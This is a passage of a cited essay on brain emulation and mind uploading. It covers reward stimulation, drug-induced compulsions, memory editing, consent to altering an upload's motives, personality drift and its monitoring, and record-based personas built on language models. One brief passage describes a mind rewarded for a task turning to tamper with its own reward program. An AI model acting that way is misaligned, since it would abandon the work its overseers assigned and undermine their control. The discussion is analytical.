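Portenoy and colleagues (1986) describe a woman who had an electrode in her thalamus to treat chronic pain. The device also gave her erotic sensations. She came to use it all day, neglected her family and hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger that turned the dial. At times she begged her family to keep the device from her, but she soon demanded it back.

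A trainer can use the same effect to teach an animal to follow directions. In *Rat navigation guided by remote control* (2002), Talwar and colleagues implanted electrodes in three places in the brains of five rats. Two stimulated the areas that receive touch from the left and right whiskers, and the third stimulated the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of fibres involved in reward. An operator with a laptop, up to 500 metres away, sent a "touch" on the left and stimulated the reward site if the rat turned left. Over ten sessions the rats learned to treat these signals as directions. The operators then steered them through pipes, along ledges, up trees and across brightly lit open spaces that rats normally avoid.

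The rats acquired a goal of sorts, to turn towards the touch and collect the reward, but only the operator had a destination in mind. If the operator had stopped sending signals when a rat was halfway up a tree, the rat would have had no reason to continue to the top. An upload under similar control would do useful things only while someone was steering it, as the objection about instructions predicts, although it would still have its own wants.

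Better training could produce a more lasting aim. People who are praised for music as children often grow up to love music for itself, and an upload's plasticity might allow something similar. But a trainer can reward only behaviour or recognisable brain activity, and different aims can produce the same behaviour. A nurse who checks prescriptions for a reward might be trying to protect patients, to please the trainer, or to get the next pulse. If she could reach the program that delivers the pulses, wanting the next pulse would lead her to turn to that program instead of checking prescriptions. Koene expects some thinking beings to learn to modify their own reward mechanisms to get more reward over time, and he sees signs that humans have already started.

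### Emulation modulation

Under the heading "emulation modulation", Bostrom discusses adjusting an emulation's inherited goals, for example with the digital equivalent of psychoactive drugs. He thinks this would be much easier to study in software than in a living brain, because researchers could run controlled experiments and reach every part of the emulated brain directly. Among existing drugs, he notes that MDMA may temporarily increase empathy and oxytocin may increase trust, though the effects seem to vary with the person and the situation.

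He makes a similar point about mood in a passage reprinted in Qualia Computing's *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017). Because an owner could adjust how good an emulation feels, an observer could infer little about its happiness from its working conditions. An upload with a terrible job might be cheerful because someone had decided that it should be.

The best evidence that a drug can change what people pursue comes from patients with Parkinson's disease. Doctors often treat them with dopamine agonists, including ropinirole, which helped KD, the inert stroke patient. *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease* (Weintraub et al., 2010) assessed 3,090 patients at 46 clinics in the United States and Canada for four kinds of compulsive behaviour. Of the patients taking an agonist, 17.1 per cent had at least one, compared with 6.9 per cent of those who weren't. Across all the patients,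 5.7 per cent bought things compulsively, 5.0 per cent had a gambling problem, 4.3 per cent binged on food and 3.5 per cent showed compulsive sexual behaviour.

The survey looked at patients at one point in time and nobody assigned the drugs at random, so it can't show by itself that the drugs caused the compulsions. But Dodd and colleagues (2005) had already described eleven patients who became compulsive gamblers on such drugs, and in those they could follow up, the gambling stopped after the drug was reduced or withdrawn. In Weintraub's study, 15.5 per cent of the patients who took ropinirole had at least one of the compulsions.

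The same kind of drug made one patient gamble and another shop, and most patients on it did neither. Doctors did not choose which effect a patient had. The drug seems to have amplified wants that came from the patient's own history and surroundings, so a patient who became a pathological gambler probably already found gambling somewhat attractive and had a casino or gambling website within reach.

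A toy calculation shows how a single dial could do this. Suppose an upload scores each activity as

pull = κ × benefit − cost

and does whatever has the strongest pull, as long as it is above zero. The dial κ sets how much benefits count compared with costs, in line with the finding of Zénon and colleagues that dopamine changes how much effort a reward seems to be worth. Say gardening has a benefit of 5 and a cost of 2, while poker has a benefit of 8 and a cost of 9, most of it money and guilt.

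| Dial κ | Pull of gardening | Pull of poker | What the upload does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.5 | −6.6 | nothing |
| 1 | 3 | −1 | gardens |
| 2 | 8 | 7 | gardens, then plays poker |
| 3 | 13 | 15 | plays poker |

Changing the single parameter κ moves the upload from inactivity to gardening and then to poker. No value of κ makes it take up beekeeping, because beekeeping isn't among the activities it is considering. An owner also couldn't easily predict that poker would overtake gardening at κ = 2⅓ without already knowing the benefits and costs of each activity for this particular person.

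Owners could get finer control by changing dopamine in one brain region but not another, or by altering serotonin and oxytocin too. These changes might make the upload more patient, sociable or anxious. But they would still only change how it pursues things in general. To make it care about one hospital's prescriptions, an owner would need to alter whatever represents that hospital in the upload's brain.

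### Editing a memory

Redondo, Kim and colleagues changed how male mice felt about one particular experience (*Bidirectional switch of the valence associated with a hippocampal contextual memory engram*, 2014). They altered the mice's neurons so that the cells active during a chosen period would later respond to light. That period included electric shocks to the feet for some mice and time with a female for others.

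The team then put each mouse in a box and switched on the light whenever the mouse entered one end. The light reactivated the cells that had been active during the earlier experience. Mice avoided that end if the experience had been the shock, and spent more time there if it had been the meeting.

Next the team reactivated the shock cells while each mouse was with a female, and the other mice's cells while they were getting shocks. When the cells were in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, mice that had avoided the light now sought it, and those that had sought it now avoided it. When the cells were in the amygdala, a region important for emotion, the preferences didn't reverse. It appears that the record of the place could take on a new emotional value, while cells that carried the emotion itself were less flexible.

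In *Memory formation in the absence of experience* (2019), Vetere, Tran and colleagues went further and gave mice a memory of something that had never happened. They used light to stimulate the cells through which a mouse detects acetophenone, a sweet-smelling chemical. At the same time, they stimulated either a punishment-linked or a reward-linked pathway into the brain's dopamine system. The mice had smelled nothing and received neither shocks nor treats. When they later had a choice between real acetophenone and another smell, the mice stimulated in the punishment pathway avoided acetophenone, and those stimulated in the reward pathway preferred it. The memory didn't form if the two kinds of stimulation came at different times.

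This is the nearest anyone has come to writing a preference into a brain, and it set only whether a smell was good or bad. It also depended on unusually convenient anatomy. The signals for acetophenone gather at a known spot near the front of a mouse's brain, in roughly the same place in every animal, but no atlas shows where a human brain represents a concept like a safe prescription.

Redondo's method suggests a way round this. The team didn't need to know the code for a place, because they let the mouse have the experience and marked whichever cells took part. An editor could show an upload a hospital pharmacy, log the neurons that fired, and strengthen their links to reward. Some human neurons would suit this method well. Quian Quiroga and colleagues (2005), recording from patients with epilepsy, found a cell that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to a drawing of her,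 and to her written name.

The editor would still face two problems. A neuron that fires for the pharmacy may also fire for the nurse's old manager, who worked there, so the upload could end up with an unexplained fondness for him. And a complex aim has a structure that a list of neurons lacks. For example, "Warn the doctor if a dose is dangerous, unless the patient is already dying and has asked for it" involves a condition, an exception and a judgement about what the patient asked for, and the editor could not produce these by changing how much the upload likes doctors, doses and dying patients.

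### Why words may be the most precise tool

The nurse could understand that rule in a few seconds because her brain already had the concepts and could combine them, and she had learned an English word for each one. An outsider can therefore use language to activate structures in her brain that they couldn't find with any microscope.

Words can also give something the kind of emotional meaning that an animal would normally learn through pain. In *Activation of the left amygdala to a cognitive representation of fear* (2001), Phelps and colleagues told volunteers that they might get an electric shock when a square of a certain colour appeared. Nobody ever got a shock, but the volunteers still sweated more when they saw that colour, and their amygdala was more active.

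Brains have plenty of possible settings. By the estimate Block cites, 31 chemical dials with ten positions each would have ten times as many combinations as there are grammatical twenty-word English sentences. But while English speakers can say which sentence means "book me a seat on the morning train", nobody knows which setting of the dials, if any, would give a brain that aim.

Words can specify a goal precisely, but an upload could understand an order perfectly and still ignore it. An owner might therefore describe the aim in words and then use reward or chemistry to make the upload care about it more. Talwar's experiments on rats suggest that reward can make an animal follow a signal, and language would provide a much more detailed one. Nobody has shown that this combination would produce a stable conviction rather than just a strong urge to comply.

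### Who can consent to new motives

Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) surveys the moral problems of making and using emulations. Chomanski's *Sims and Vulnerability* (2022) takes up Sandberg's warning that an emulation's mental states can be "erased or changed by anybody with access to the system". According to Gizmodo, Sandberg also worries about illegal copies and who would own a brain scan.

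Chomanski tests this with a story about a man called Balthasar. A genie offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child with good prospects, but will put a device in the child that lets Balthasar, and only him, alter the child's personality, intelligence and moods, or kill the child, by remote control. Chomanski thinks it would be permissible for Balthasar to accept if everyone in his world reliably acts justly, but not if people there are selfish and cruel. He concludes that whether making emulations is acceptable depends mainly on the institutions that restrain whoever controls them.

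He favours many competing institutions over a single central one. An upload that could move to another host would have some protection from a bad one. But Shulman gives a reason to doubt that competition would be good for uploads. If an alteration makes emulations more productive but risks insanity or changed values, hosts that refuse to use it may lose out to hosts that use it. Competition would protect uploads only if the hosts' customers were the uploads themselves rather than their employers.

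Chomanski also says that an emulation can't agree to its vulnerability in advance, because it doesn't exist yet. This is less clear for an upload, which would remember signing the form. The nurse may have agreed to specific changes, such as having her longing for her children reduced if she could never see them. But she would not have to live as the upload, which might feel differently once it woke. Treating her signature as final would bind the upload more than earlier consent binds a living patient, who can usually withdraw it.

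Asking for the upload's consent after the change doesn't solve the problem either. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, discuss an imaginary emulation called Emma. Her makers built her by averaging thousands of brain scans, so she isn't anyone's upload, but the argument applies to uploads too. The makers erase beliefs they dislike and cause her fear or stress whenever she has an unwanted thought, until she stops having it. They also make her new values feel authentic and make her averse to examining them. By the end, Emma would say that she is happy to work for nothing. Bradley and Saad call this brainwashing, and hold that consent produced by deception and brainwashing doesn't excuse the treatment.

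Giving an upload goals could be defended by comparison with raising children, who don't choose their first motives either. Parents, teachers and advertisers shape them without their agreement, and the adults they become are usually glad of the result. But a child can argue, rebel and compare its parents with other people's. Bradley and Saad object that Emma's makers bypass the normal ways in which she forms beliefs, and do it for their own benefit. An owner who persuades an upload on the three-hundredth attempt uses arguments throughout and still seems to do something quite similar, so the difference between acceptable and objectionable influence can't simply be the difference between talking and rewiring.

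Doctors have faced a small version of the problem. Leentjens and colleagues (2004) treated a 62-year-old man severely disabled by Parkinson's disease. Electrical stimulation of his brain let him move again but also made him manic, and he ran up large debts. The doctors switched the stimulator off, which left him bedridden but able to think clearly, and asked him what he wanted. He chose to have it on and to live in a psychiatric ward.

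Leaving the decision to the unaltered man seems right, and an upload's owners could do the same by always restoring its old settings before they ask. This works only if they have kept those settings and the upload can refuse without being harmed. An upload that expects to be deleted if it refuses has the same choice as Stalin's scientists had.

### Trying the change on a copy first

Before an upload accepts a change, engineers could copy it, alter the copy, and let the two meet, which is impossible for a patient. The nurse's upload could spend an afternoon with a version of itself that no longer missed the children, and decide whether it wanted to be like that. Bostrom suggests a similar test for groups of emulations, in which a few receive an enhancement first and a panel of emulations that haven't had it decides whether it has corrupted the first group.

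This would give better information than any consent form. It would also avoid relying on the altered copy's approval, which the alteration may have caused. The panel would have the opposite bias, since it would judge every new value by the old ones, but wrongly rejecting a change is safer than wrongly accepting one if someone can always make the change later.

The objection is that if the upload is a person, so are its copies. Shulman expects most experimental changes to leave an emulation impaired or mentally ill, and says that such experiments would be feasible only if researchers could delete the failures and reuse the computing power. If one change in a thousand were an improvement, researchers would typically make hundreds of damaged minds before finding it. Each would remember agreeing to the test, probably while hoping to be the unaltered copy.

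Shulman answers that some people wouldn't mind. A person who thinks what matters is that someone with their memories and character survives might regard the deletion of a copy as no worse than forgetting an evening. He cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that people would survive a machine that destroyed their body and built an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought they would die. He notes that the question was about one's future self, not about a sibling copy made from the same file. Someone can also hold this view sincerely before the test and abandon it on learning that they are the copy due for deletion.

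Another reply is that the engineers could compensate the copies, for example by giving each a long stretch of pleasure. Bradley and Saad doubt that they would, since most people who buy meat don't pay extra for animals that lived happily. They add that a benefit doesn't cancel a wrong, and that a gift to one person can't repair a wrong to another. The last point matters most here, because by the time anyone could compensate them, the upload that gains from the experiment and the copies that suffer in it are different individuals.

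Storing the failed copies would be less drastic than deleting them. Bostrom observes that stopping an emulation and losing its file are separate events, whereas a human death normally involves both. Engineers could pause a damaged copy until they knew how to repair it. This would avoid killing the copy but would not address whatever it went through before the pause, and a company in a hurry might never repair it.

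Short tests would also miss slow effects. Some of the patients Dodd and colleagues described started gambling only after many months on the drug. To catch such effects, testers would have to run a copy for months of its own time. By then it could have made friends and plans, and the testers would have to ask whether they were still entitled to switch it off.

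## Would it stay like the person it was copied from?

Everyone changes over ten years, so it would be unfair to expect an upload not to. It is more reasonable to compare how much the upload has changed since the scan with how much the person would have changed in the same time if they had lived. Suppose the nurse died at 35 and would have been calmer and less fond of parties by 45. An upload that changes in the same way has stayed like her, while one that still has a 35-year-old's outlook after ten years of experience has become less like her.

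Nobody could measure the second distance directly, because the 45-year-old nurse would never exist. Testers would have to estimate it from how much she changed between 25 and 35, or from other people her age. They would also have to compare changes over the same length of time. After a week of running, the upload should differ from her no more than she used to change in a week.

Sandberg and Bostrom mention another standard, a personalised Turing test, which an emulation passes if people who knew the person can't tell its replies from the person's. Friends might notice problems, such as an out-of-character joke, before a questionnaire revealed them. But they would be comparing the upload with someone they remember, and might mistake normal change with age for a fault, because people underestimate how much personalities change. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright,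 Krämer and colleagues (2026) asked 887 Americans how much various things change between the ages of 15 and 90. Respondents expected the "Big Five" traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness) to change less than almost anything else on the list. But in data on 166,971 people from four countries, average changes in these traits were about as large as changes in health, income and life satisfaction, and often larger.

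### How much people change

Psychologists often measure the stability of a trait by testing the same group twice and correlating the scores. A correlation of 1 means everyone kept their place relative to the others, and 0 means the first scores don't help predict the second. Roberts and DelVecchio (2000), in *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age*, combined 3,217 correlations from 152 long-term studies and estimated the correlation between tests taken 6.7 years apart for people of different ages.

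If scores are equally spread out at both tests, a correlation r corresponds to a typical shift of √(2(1 − r)) standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how much people differ from one another.

| Age | Correlation over 6.7 years | Typical shift, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Childhood | 0.31 | 1.17 |
| College years | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| 30 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| 50 to 70 | about 0.74 | 0.72 |

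These shifts are surprisingly large, but some of the change comes from the questionnaires. In *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?*, the average correlation was 0.68 between the first and third years and 0.69 between the third and sixth. If all of that change had been real and lasting, and the two stages had been independent, the correlation over the whole period would have been about 0.68 × 0.69, or 0.47, but it was 0.56. Some students had probably answered carelessly or been tested in a bad week.

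*Personality Stability and Change* (2022), a newer analysis of trait stability in more than 178,000 people, found little increase in stability after age 25. Roberts and DelVecchio had found that stability kept rising until about age 50. The disagreement affects how much change testers should allow as an upload of a 30-year-old ages.

Correlations also don't show changes that everyone shares. If a whole group became more conscientious by the same amount, the correlation between their old and new scores would still be 1. *Patterns of mean-level change in personality traits across the life course* (2006) combined 92 samples and found that people become more conscientious, more emotionally stable and more socially dominant, especially between 20 and 40. An upload of a 25-year-old that kept exactly her old scores would slowly come to score lower on these traits relative to her friends.

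However, personality scores can't show whose upload it is. Five numbers describe a person so roughly that, among millions of strangers, some would match the nurse's old scores more closely than she would have herself seven years later. Testers would also have to check her memories, skills and attachments.

### Two runs from one saved state

An upload's moment-to-moment activity would differ from the original's almost at once. Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, tested how quickly identical copies diverge in a model of a small piece of rat cortex, with 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses. They saved the model's complete state mid-run and resumed it twice, using different random numbers for the noise in its synapses and ion channels. Within 20 milliseconds, the voltages in the two runs differed more than half as much as voltages in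 unrelated runs do.

When Nolte and colleagues removed the noise to make the model fully predictable, a run with one extra spike in one neuron still diverged from a run without it, though more slowly than when the noise was present.

The runs stayed alike in other ways. The number of spikes most neurons fired in a second varied less from run to run than random firing would produce. Weak signals from the thalamus briefly overcame the network's chaos, making neurons fire at nearly the same millisecond in each run. This shows that a network can be unpredictable in detail and still respond reliably, though a tiny patch of model cortex can't show how a whole brain would behave.

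So the upload might hum a different tune than the nurse would have, and this wouldn't matter. Experience can still turn small differences into large ones. If one copy answers the phone and another misses the call, they may have different friends a year later. But the nurse's own life was full of such accidents, so by the self-comparison standard these differences are ordinary change.

A change in the upload's dispositions is more serious if nothing in its experience would have changed the nurse in the same way. A year of night shifts might have made her short-tempered, for example, but if the upload becomes short-tempered during a pleasant year with its friends, something may be wrong with the model.

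### How small errors add up

A simple calculation shows why errors too small to notice in a day can matter after years. Let x be how far one of the upload's traits has moved from where it should be, in standard deviations. Each day it changes like this:

x(tomorrow) = (1 − k) × x(today) + b + random error

The random error has a typical size of 0.01 and is as likely to be positive as negative. The number b is a steady bias in one direction. The number k is a restoring pull, which removes a fixed fraction of the deviation each day.

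With no pull and no bias, random errors partly cancel, so the typical deviation grows with the square root of time. After N days it is 0.01 × √N, which is 0.60 after ten years. With a pull of 1 per cent a day, it levels off at 0.01/√(1 − 0.99²), or about 0.07. A steady bias doesn't cancel. The last two rows of the table have no random error and a bias, b, of 0.001, which is a tenth of the size of the random error used above.

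| | After a month | After a year | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors, no pull | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| Random errors, pull of 1 per cent a day | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Steady bias, no pull | 0.03 | 0.37 | 3.65 |
| Steady bias, pull of 1 per cent a day | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the daily error of a trait in an emulation, but they show that a steady bias is worse than random error. After ten years with nothing pulling the trait back, the bias has moved it 3.65 standard deviations, which would make a person of average anxiety one of the most anxious people in a large town.

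The random drift of 0.60 is less alarming, because ordinary people's scores move by about 0.72 in under seven years, even in late middle age. But without anything to pull it back, the drift would keep growing, reaching 1.9 after a century. In studies of people lasting up to 42 years, by contrast, the correlation between old and new scores falls as the interval gets longer but levels off well above zero. This suggests that something keeps pulling a person back towards their usual character.

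### How living brains stay stable

Part of the pull comes from neurons regulating their own activity, which neuroscientists call homeostatic plasticity. Turrigiano and colleagues (1998) blocked inhibition in cultures of rat cortex. The neurons at first fired much more than usual, but over two days their excitatory synapses weakened and their firing returned almost to normal. Each neuron seemed to multiply the strengths of all these synapses by about the same factor. If three synapses have strengths of 2, 4 and 10, multiplying by 0.8 gives 1.6, 3.2 and 8. The neuron becomes quieter, but the strongest synapse is still five times as strong as the weakest, so whatever learning had stored in their relative strengths can survive.

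Living brains also change a lot while behaviour stays the same. In *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* (2020), Rule, Loback and colleagues analysed recordings from mice that had already learned to run through a virtual maze. Many neurons in the parietal cortex fired only when the mouse was at a particular place in the maze. Of the neurons most clearly tied to one place, 60 per cent had changed their response after two weeks and 80 per cent after 30 days, although the mice performed as well as before. Neuroscientists call this representational drift.

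A part of the brain that relied on the old pattern would gradually lose track of where the mouse was. Rule and colleagues showed this with a decoder, a formula that estimates the mouse's position from a weighted sum of the neurons' activity. A decoder fitted to one day's recordings did worse on days further from that one. But changing its weights by roughly 12 to 25 per cent per session was enough to keep up with the changing activity. In a living brain, ordinary synaptic plasticity could probably make changes of this size.

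The brain would still need some way to determine which weights to change. Micou and O’Leary (2026), in *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout*, built a decoder that is given what each neuron responds to on the first day and afterwards receives only the neurons' activity. It detects changes in which neurons fire together. In simulations, this works better if a few neurons switch suddenly than if all of them shift slightly, because a small shift looks like noise. Neurons in two areas of mouse cortex did switch suddenly. One dataset came from the maze experiment that Rule and colleagues had used, so the two papers aren't fully independent. Micou and O’Leary also don't claim that brains use their decoder.

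Some of the measured drift may come from slight differences in the input to the brain each time an animal sees a scene. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* attributes part of it to changes in how animals take in the scene. Still, researchers have found drift in many parts of the brain, and *Representations in human primary visual cortex drift over time* describes it in people.

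According to *Memory engram stability and flexibility*, drift could be a flaw the brain has to work around, a way to help the brain keep learning, or a marker of when events happened. *Stability through plasticity* (Natrajan and Fitzgerald, 2025) offers a theory of why drift does so little harm. A brain can store the same memory in many different arrangements of synapses, and arrangements that withstand further changes are more common than fragile ones, so random changes tend to lead to a sturdier arrangement.

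The brain also seems to control some drift. In *The dentate gyrus controls hippocampal representational drift*, GoodSmith, Madar and colleagues (2026) inhibited one type of cell in the hippocampus of mice in familiar virtual surroundings, which markedly reduced drift in a neighbouring area. An emulation with a small error in those cells might drift too much or too little, even if every synapse in the neighbouring area were correct.

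This is encouraging for uploading, because a mind evidently doesn't depend on every neuron keeping the same role. But the processes that keep the mind stable have to keep working for as long as the emulation runs.

### When learning is missing or wrong

A modeller could try to prevent drift by leaving plasticity out. The case of Henry Molaison, known as patient H.M., shows part of what the upload would lose. In 1953, surgeons treating his epilepsy removed most of the hippocampus on both sides of his brain. He could still hold a conversation and remembered much of his earlier life, but for the remaining 55 years he formed almost no new lasting memories of events. He did get better at tracing a star while watching his hand in a mirror, though he didn't remember practising. An upload without plasticity would be worse off than H.M. because it couldn't learn even a skill like this.

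By the self-comparison standard, such an upload would become less like the nurse every year, though it might seem perfectly preserved because it would greet each visitor with her old warmth. It might also be less stable than its makers hoped. *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* uses a model to show that changes in how easily neurons fire can produce drift by themselves.

Small errors in plasticity are harder to detect. Suppose an error in the learning rule makes a synapse lose 0.1 per cent of its strength every day. In five minutes of brain time, the length of the Fudan simulation, it would lose about 0.0003 per cent, too little for any test to detect. It would lose 31 per cent after a year and 97 per cent after ten years. If the error affected mainly the synapses that hold old memories, the upload would slowly forget its childhood.

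Modellers have little data for correcting such a rule. Zanichelli and colleagues rate models by how long they can keep learning, from seconds to years, but they note that even the longest brain recordings in any animal cover less than a hundredth of its lifespan. Kyllmann and Keesey add that a connectome shows a brain at one moment and doesn't show how its synapses rewire over a lifetime. Anything else the scan missed would make the rule even harder to get right.

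### Unstable firing, lost sleep and wrong chemistry

Neurons also have to keep adjusting how easily they fire. Most of a neuron's proteins last only days or weeks, so the cell constantly replaces its ion channels while keeping its behaviour much the same. In an emulation without this regulation, learning could strengthen synapses until they caused runaway activity like Flysim's. A milder failure, confined to circuits for fear or anger, might look like a change of temperament.

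Sleep helps regulate how much neurons fire. Turrigiano's group disturbed the firing of neurons in the visual cortex of rats by closing or reopening one eye, then followed the neurons as they recovered. Neurons that fired too little recovered while the rats were awake and active (Hengen and colleagues, 2016), while those that fired too much recovered during sleep (Torrado Pacheco and colleagues, 2021). An owner who removed sleep from an upload to get more work out of it might therefore also remove the correction for too much firing, leaving a steady bias towards too much activity.

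The upload might not notice if it changed. Van Dongen and colleagues (2003) limited volunteers to six hours in bed a night for two weeks. By the end, their performance on some tests was as poor as after a night or more without sleep, yet they rated themselves only slightly sleepy.

Wrong neuromodulator levels could also steadily bias the upload's behavior. Every test in the first week might miss a small shortage of simulated dopamine, yet the shortage could still make the upload start slightly fewer things each day and slowly lose the friends and habits that had kept it active. This change would be accidental, unlike an owner's deliberate changes to the upload's motives, and nobody would be looking for its effects.

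### Isolation and speed

Research on twins and families suggests that personality becomes more stable with age mainly because of people's environments. The nurse's colleagues, for example, expected her to be punctual, and her choir met every Tuesday. Without these expectations and routines, an upload of her would lack some of what kept her character stable, even if its brain model were perfect.

Long isolation may also affect the brain directly. Stahn and colleagues (2019) scanned nine people before and after 14 months at an Antarctic research station and found that part of the hippocampus had shrunk by about 7 per cent compared with a control group. The sample was small, and monotony or darkness may have mattered as much as the lack of company.

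Running fast would isolate an upload even among friends. Hanson expects a typical em to run about a thousand times as fast as a human brain. At that speed, a question that takes a friend five seconds to ask would last 83 minutes for the upload. If its supervisors went home for a two-day weekend, it would live through five and a half years. The ten years of drift in the table would take less than four calendar days.

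A fast upload could have company if others ran at the same speed, but they might all drift together, with nobody living at ordinary human speed there to notice. The upload would also soon be older than any human has ever been. Hanson expects ems to become less flexible with experience and eventually retire, even on new hardware. No study of personality covers a 200-year-old, so the self-comparison standard can't be applied at that age.

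### Monitoring and correction

It is better to monitor behaviour and overall levels of activity than to check whether individual neurons still respond as they did on the first day. Most of the neurons with clear preferences in a healthy mouse change their responses within a month, so an alarm based on such changes would go off constantly. Single tests are too crude to detect a deviation of 0.1, but testers could repeat them on a saved copy, which wouldn't remember its earlier answers.

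Copies could also help separate bias from random error. Suppose engineers start 16 copies from one saved state and let each live for a year. With the errors in the table and no pull, random error would typically leave each copy 0.19 from where it should be, but the average of all 16 would be off by only about 0.05. A bias of 0.001 a day would move the average by 0.37, so it would stand out clearly. However, each copy may be a person, with a year of life to lose.

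Once testers find a deviation, engineers could pull the upload back towards a baseline. If they did this to every synapse, they would also gradually undo whatever it had learned. A pull of 1 per cent a day halves any change in 69 days, so half of the nurse's new Portuguese would be gone by then. A pull of 10 per cent a day would hold the trait more tightly, at about 0.02 instead of 0.07, but would halve new learning in a week.

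Correcting individual neurons could do harm even if the baseline were accurate. After a year of representational drift, the rest of the brain would have adapted to the neurons' new roles, and restoring their old roles would scramble the signals. Engineers would do better to correct general quantities, such as average firing rates or the amount of dopamine released. This would leave learned differences between synapses mostly intact, but it couldn't repair faults in them.

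### Restarting from a saved copy

The most reliable way to restore an upload's character is to go back to an earlier copy. Sandberg and Bostrom list back-up copies among the possible benefits of brain emulation for individuals. But the upload would lose everything it had learned since the copy was made. If the nurse's upload goes back five years, it loses five years of friendships, and its friends will remember conversations that it doesn't. It could read a diary of the missing years, but the events would seem to have happened to someone else.

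Families might find it easier to accept an upload that had lost memories than one whose character had changed. Strohminger and Nichols (2015) asked relatives of people with dementia and other degenerative diseases how far the patient still seemed like the same person. Changes in moral character had the largest effect on their answers, while memory loss had no measurable effect.

Frequent saving reduces the loss only if someone notices the fault quickly. If testers can't detect a deviation smaller than 0.1 and the bias adds 0.001 a day, the fault goes unnoticed for 100 days, and every copy saved in that time contains some of the drift. Engineers would therefore have to keep much older copies too. They would also have to correct the cause, because a restarted upload with the same biased learning rule would drift in the same direction. If the drift had been random, the restarted upload would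 drift somewhere else.

### Who decides what counts as a fault

Suppose the nurse's upload gives up nursing, leaves the choir and becomes religious. Its employer might call this a malfunction and ask to go back to last year's copy. The upload might say it had finally worked out what it wanted, and the nurse's children might agree with either of them.

Whether people think someone is still the same person after a change depends partly on whether they approve of the change. Tobia (2015) gave volunteers versions of the story of Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose character changed after an iron rod went through his head. The volunteers were more inclined to think he was still the same person if he had become kinder than if he had become crueller. Wright and colleagues suggest that people may not count a change towards someone's "true self" as a change in personality. An employer who valued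 obedience could sincerely see a more obedient upload as the real person.

Engineers could get some evidence by restarting the upload from before the change and giving it different experiences that year. If it becomes religious only after meeting a particular friend, the change looks like learning. If it becomes religious whatever happens, the cause is probably in the model or in the nurse herself. The test can't separate those two explanations, because some people would have changed in any surroundings.

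Knowing exactly what caused a change wouldn't settle what to do about it. If the nurse had been going to develop Alzheimer's disease, a model accurate enough to include the disease would develop it too, and by the self-comparison standard it would be staying like her. Almost everyone would still want the upload repaired. But engineers could use the same tools to remove its wish to resign, so whoever profits from its work shouldn't have the power to order a repair. The upload should normally have the final say, but it may be unable to judge a fault that affects its judgement. In that case, an independent doctor could consult an earlier copy, which would know what the nurse used to want but nothing about the years it was being asked to erase.

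## What if the upload is built from a person's records instead of the brain?

Some people hope to rebuild a person from letters, messages, recordings and interviews instead of from the brain. The result would be a record-based persona, a program that talks and acts as the records suggest the person would. Records cost far less to collect than a brain scan, and people can collect them while they are alive. But the objection that stored data needs something else to make it act applies much more to a persona than to a brain emulation.

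### Mindfiles and mindware

The entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt calls the records a "mindfile" and the software that would animate them "mindware". According to Macmillan's page for her book *Virtually Human*, anyone who blogs or shares photos online has already begun a mindfile. In *What is Mindware?*, she says that mindware relies on a mindfile as Microsoft Word relies on a text file. Without one, she says, mindware would think and feel as little as a newborn baby, but with a real person's mindfile it would become a "mindclone" that thinks and feels as that person does.

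Rothblatt accepts part of the objection. Communications of the ACM quotes her as saying that an entire data set is "still not a repetition of that individual", and that she needs algorithms to tie the data together.

Her mindware would search the mindfile for words, facial expressions and signs of feeling, use them to score the person on a set of personality traits, and add the facts of the person's life. It would then hold thousands of mock conversations, compare them with real ones in the mindfile, and adjust its settings by trial and error until nobody could tell the two apart. Where the records had gaps, it would make reasoned guesses or fill in whatever is usual in the person's culture.

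Rothblatt argues that scoring five traits from −100 to +100 could fit anyone closely, because it allows 201⁵ possible personalities, or about 328 billion, far more than the number of people alive. But a set of scores could be unique to one person and still describe that person poorly, just as a bank account number identifies a customer without describing their temper.

### A language model given a life story

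The nearest thing to mindware today is a language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word. Engineers make a persona by putting someone's records, such as an interview transcript, into the model's input with an instruction to answer as that person would. The model calculates how likely each possible next word is, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats until it picks a marker that ends the reply.

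A persona built from a person's records runs on a language model, whose parameters come mostly from the writing of millions of other people, while a faithful brain emulation gets its parameters from the person's own brain. The person's records are usually only part of the model's input. The model stops when it produces an end marker, and nothing changes until a program calls it again. An emulation has no end marker, because each state leads to another for as long as the computer runs.

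A persona therefore needs extra software to do anything unprompted. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) describes language-model agents as systems that complete tasks through a loop of perceiving, reasoning and acting. In practice, a program calls the model repeatedly, each time giving it a goal, notes from earlier calls, and a list of tools such as web search or email. In *Generative Agents* (2023), for example, characters in a simulated town have stored memories and long-term plans, so an experimenter can ask one of them what it will be doing at ten the next morning. *From Language to Action* (2025), a review of such systems, says their proactivity lies in being able to reason and plan "when asked".

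The goal doesn't have to be a specific task. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave six models a memory, a way to message an operator, and a prompt that included the sentence "You have no external task and can do what you want". Each model had three runs, in which software called it ten times in a row and passed its last reply back to it. The model took up a project in seven of the 18 runs, experimented on itself in four, and philosophised about its own nature in the other seven. In one run, OpenAI's o3 chose ant colonies as its topic, designed an algorithm based on "negative pheromones", wrote code it couldn't run, and found four bugs in it.

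So a model in a loop can find something to do without a task, though Szeider's prompt also told the models they had to choose what to explore. Their choices depended largely on the model. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 took up projects in every run, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 explored its own nature in every run.

None of these models was imitating a particular person. If personas behave as these models did, a persona of the nurse might write philosophy on one company's model and design algorithms on another's, although she had never done either. Engineers could test this by giving the same records to several models, setting no task, and comparing what the personas choose to do.

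### Where the persona's goals come from

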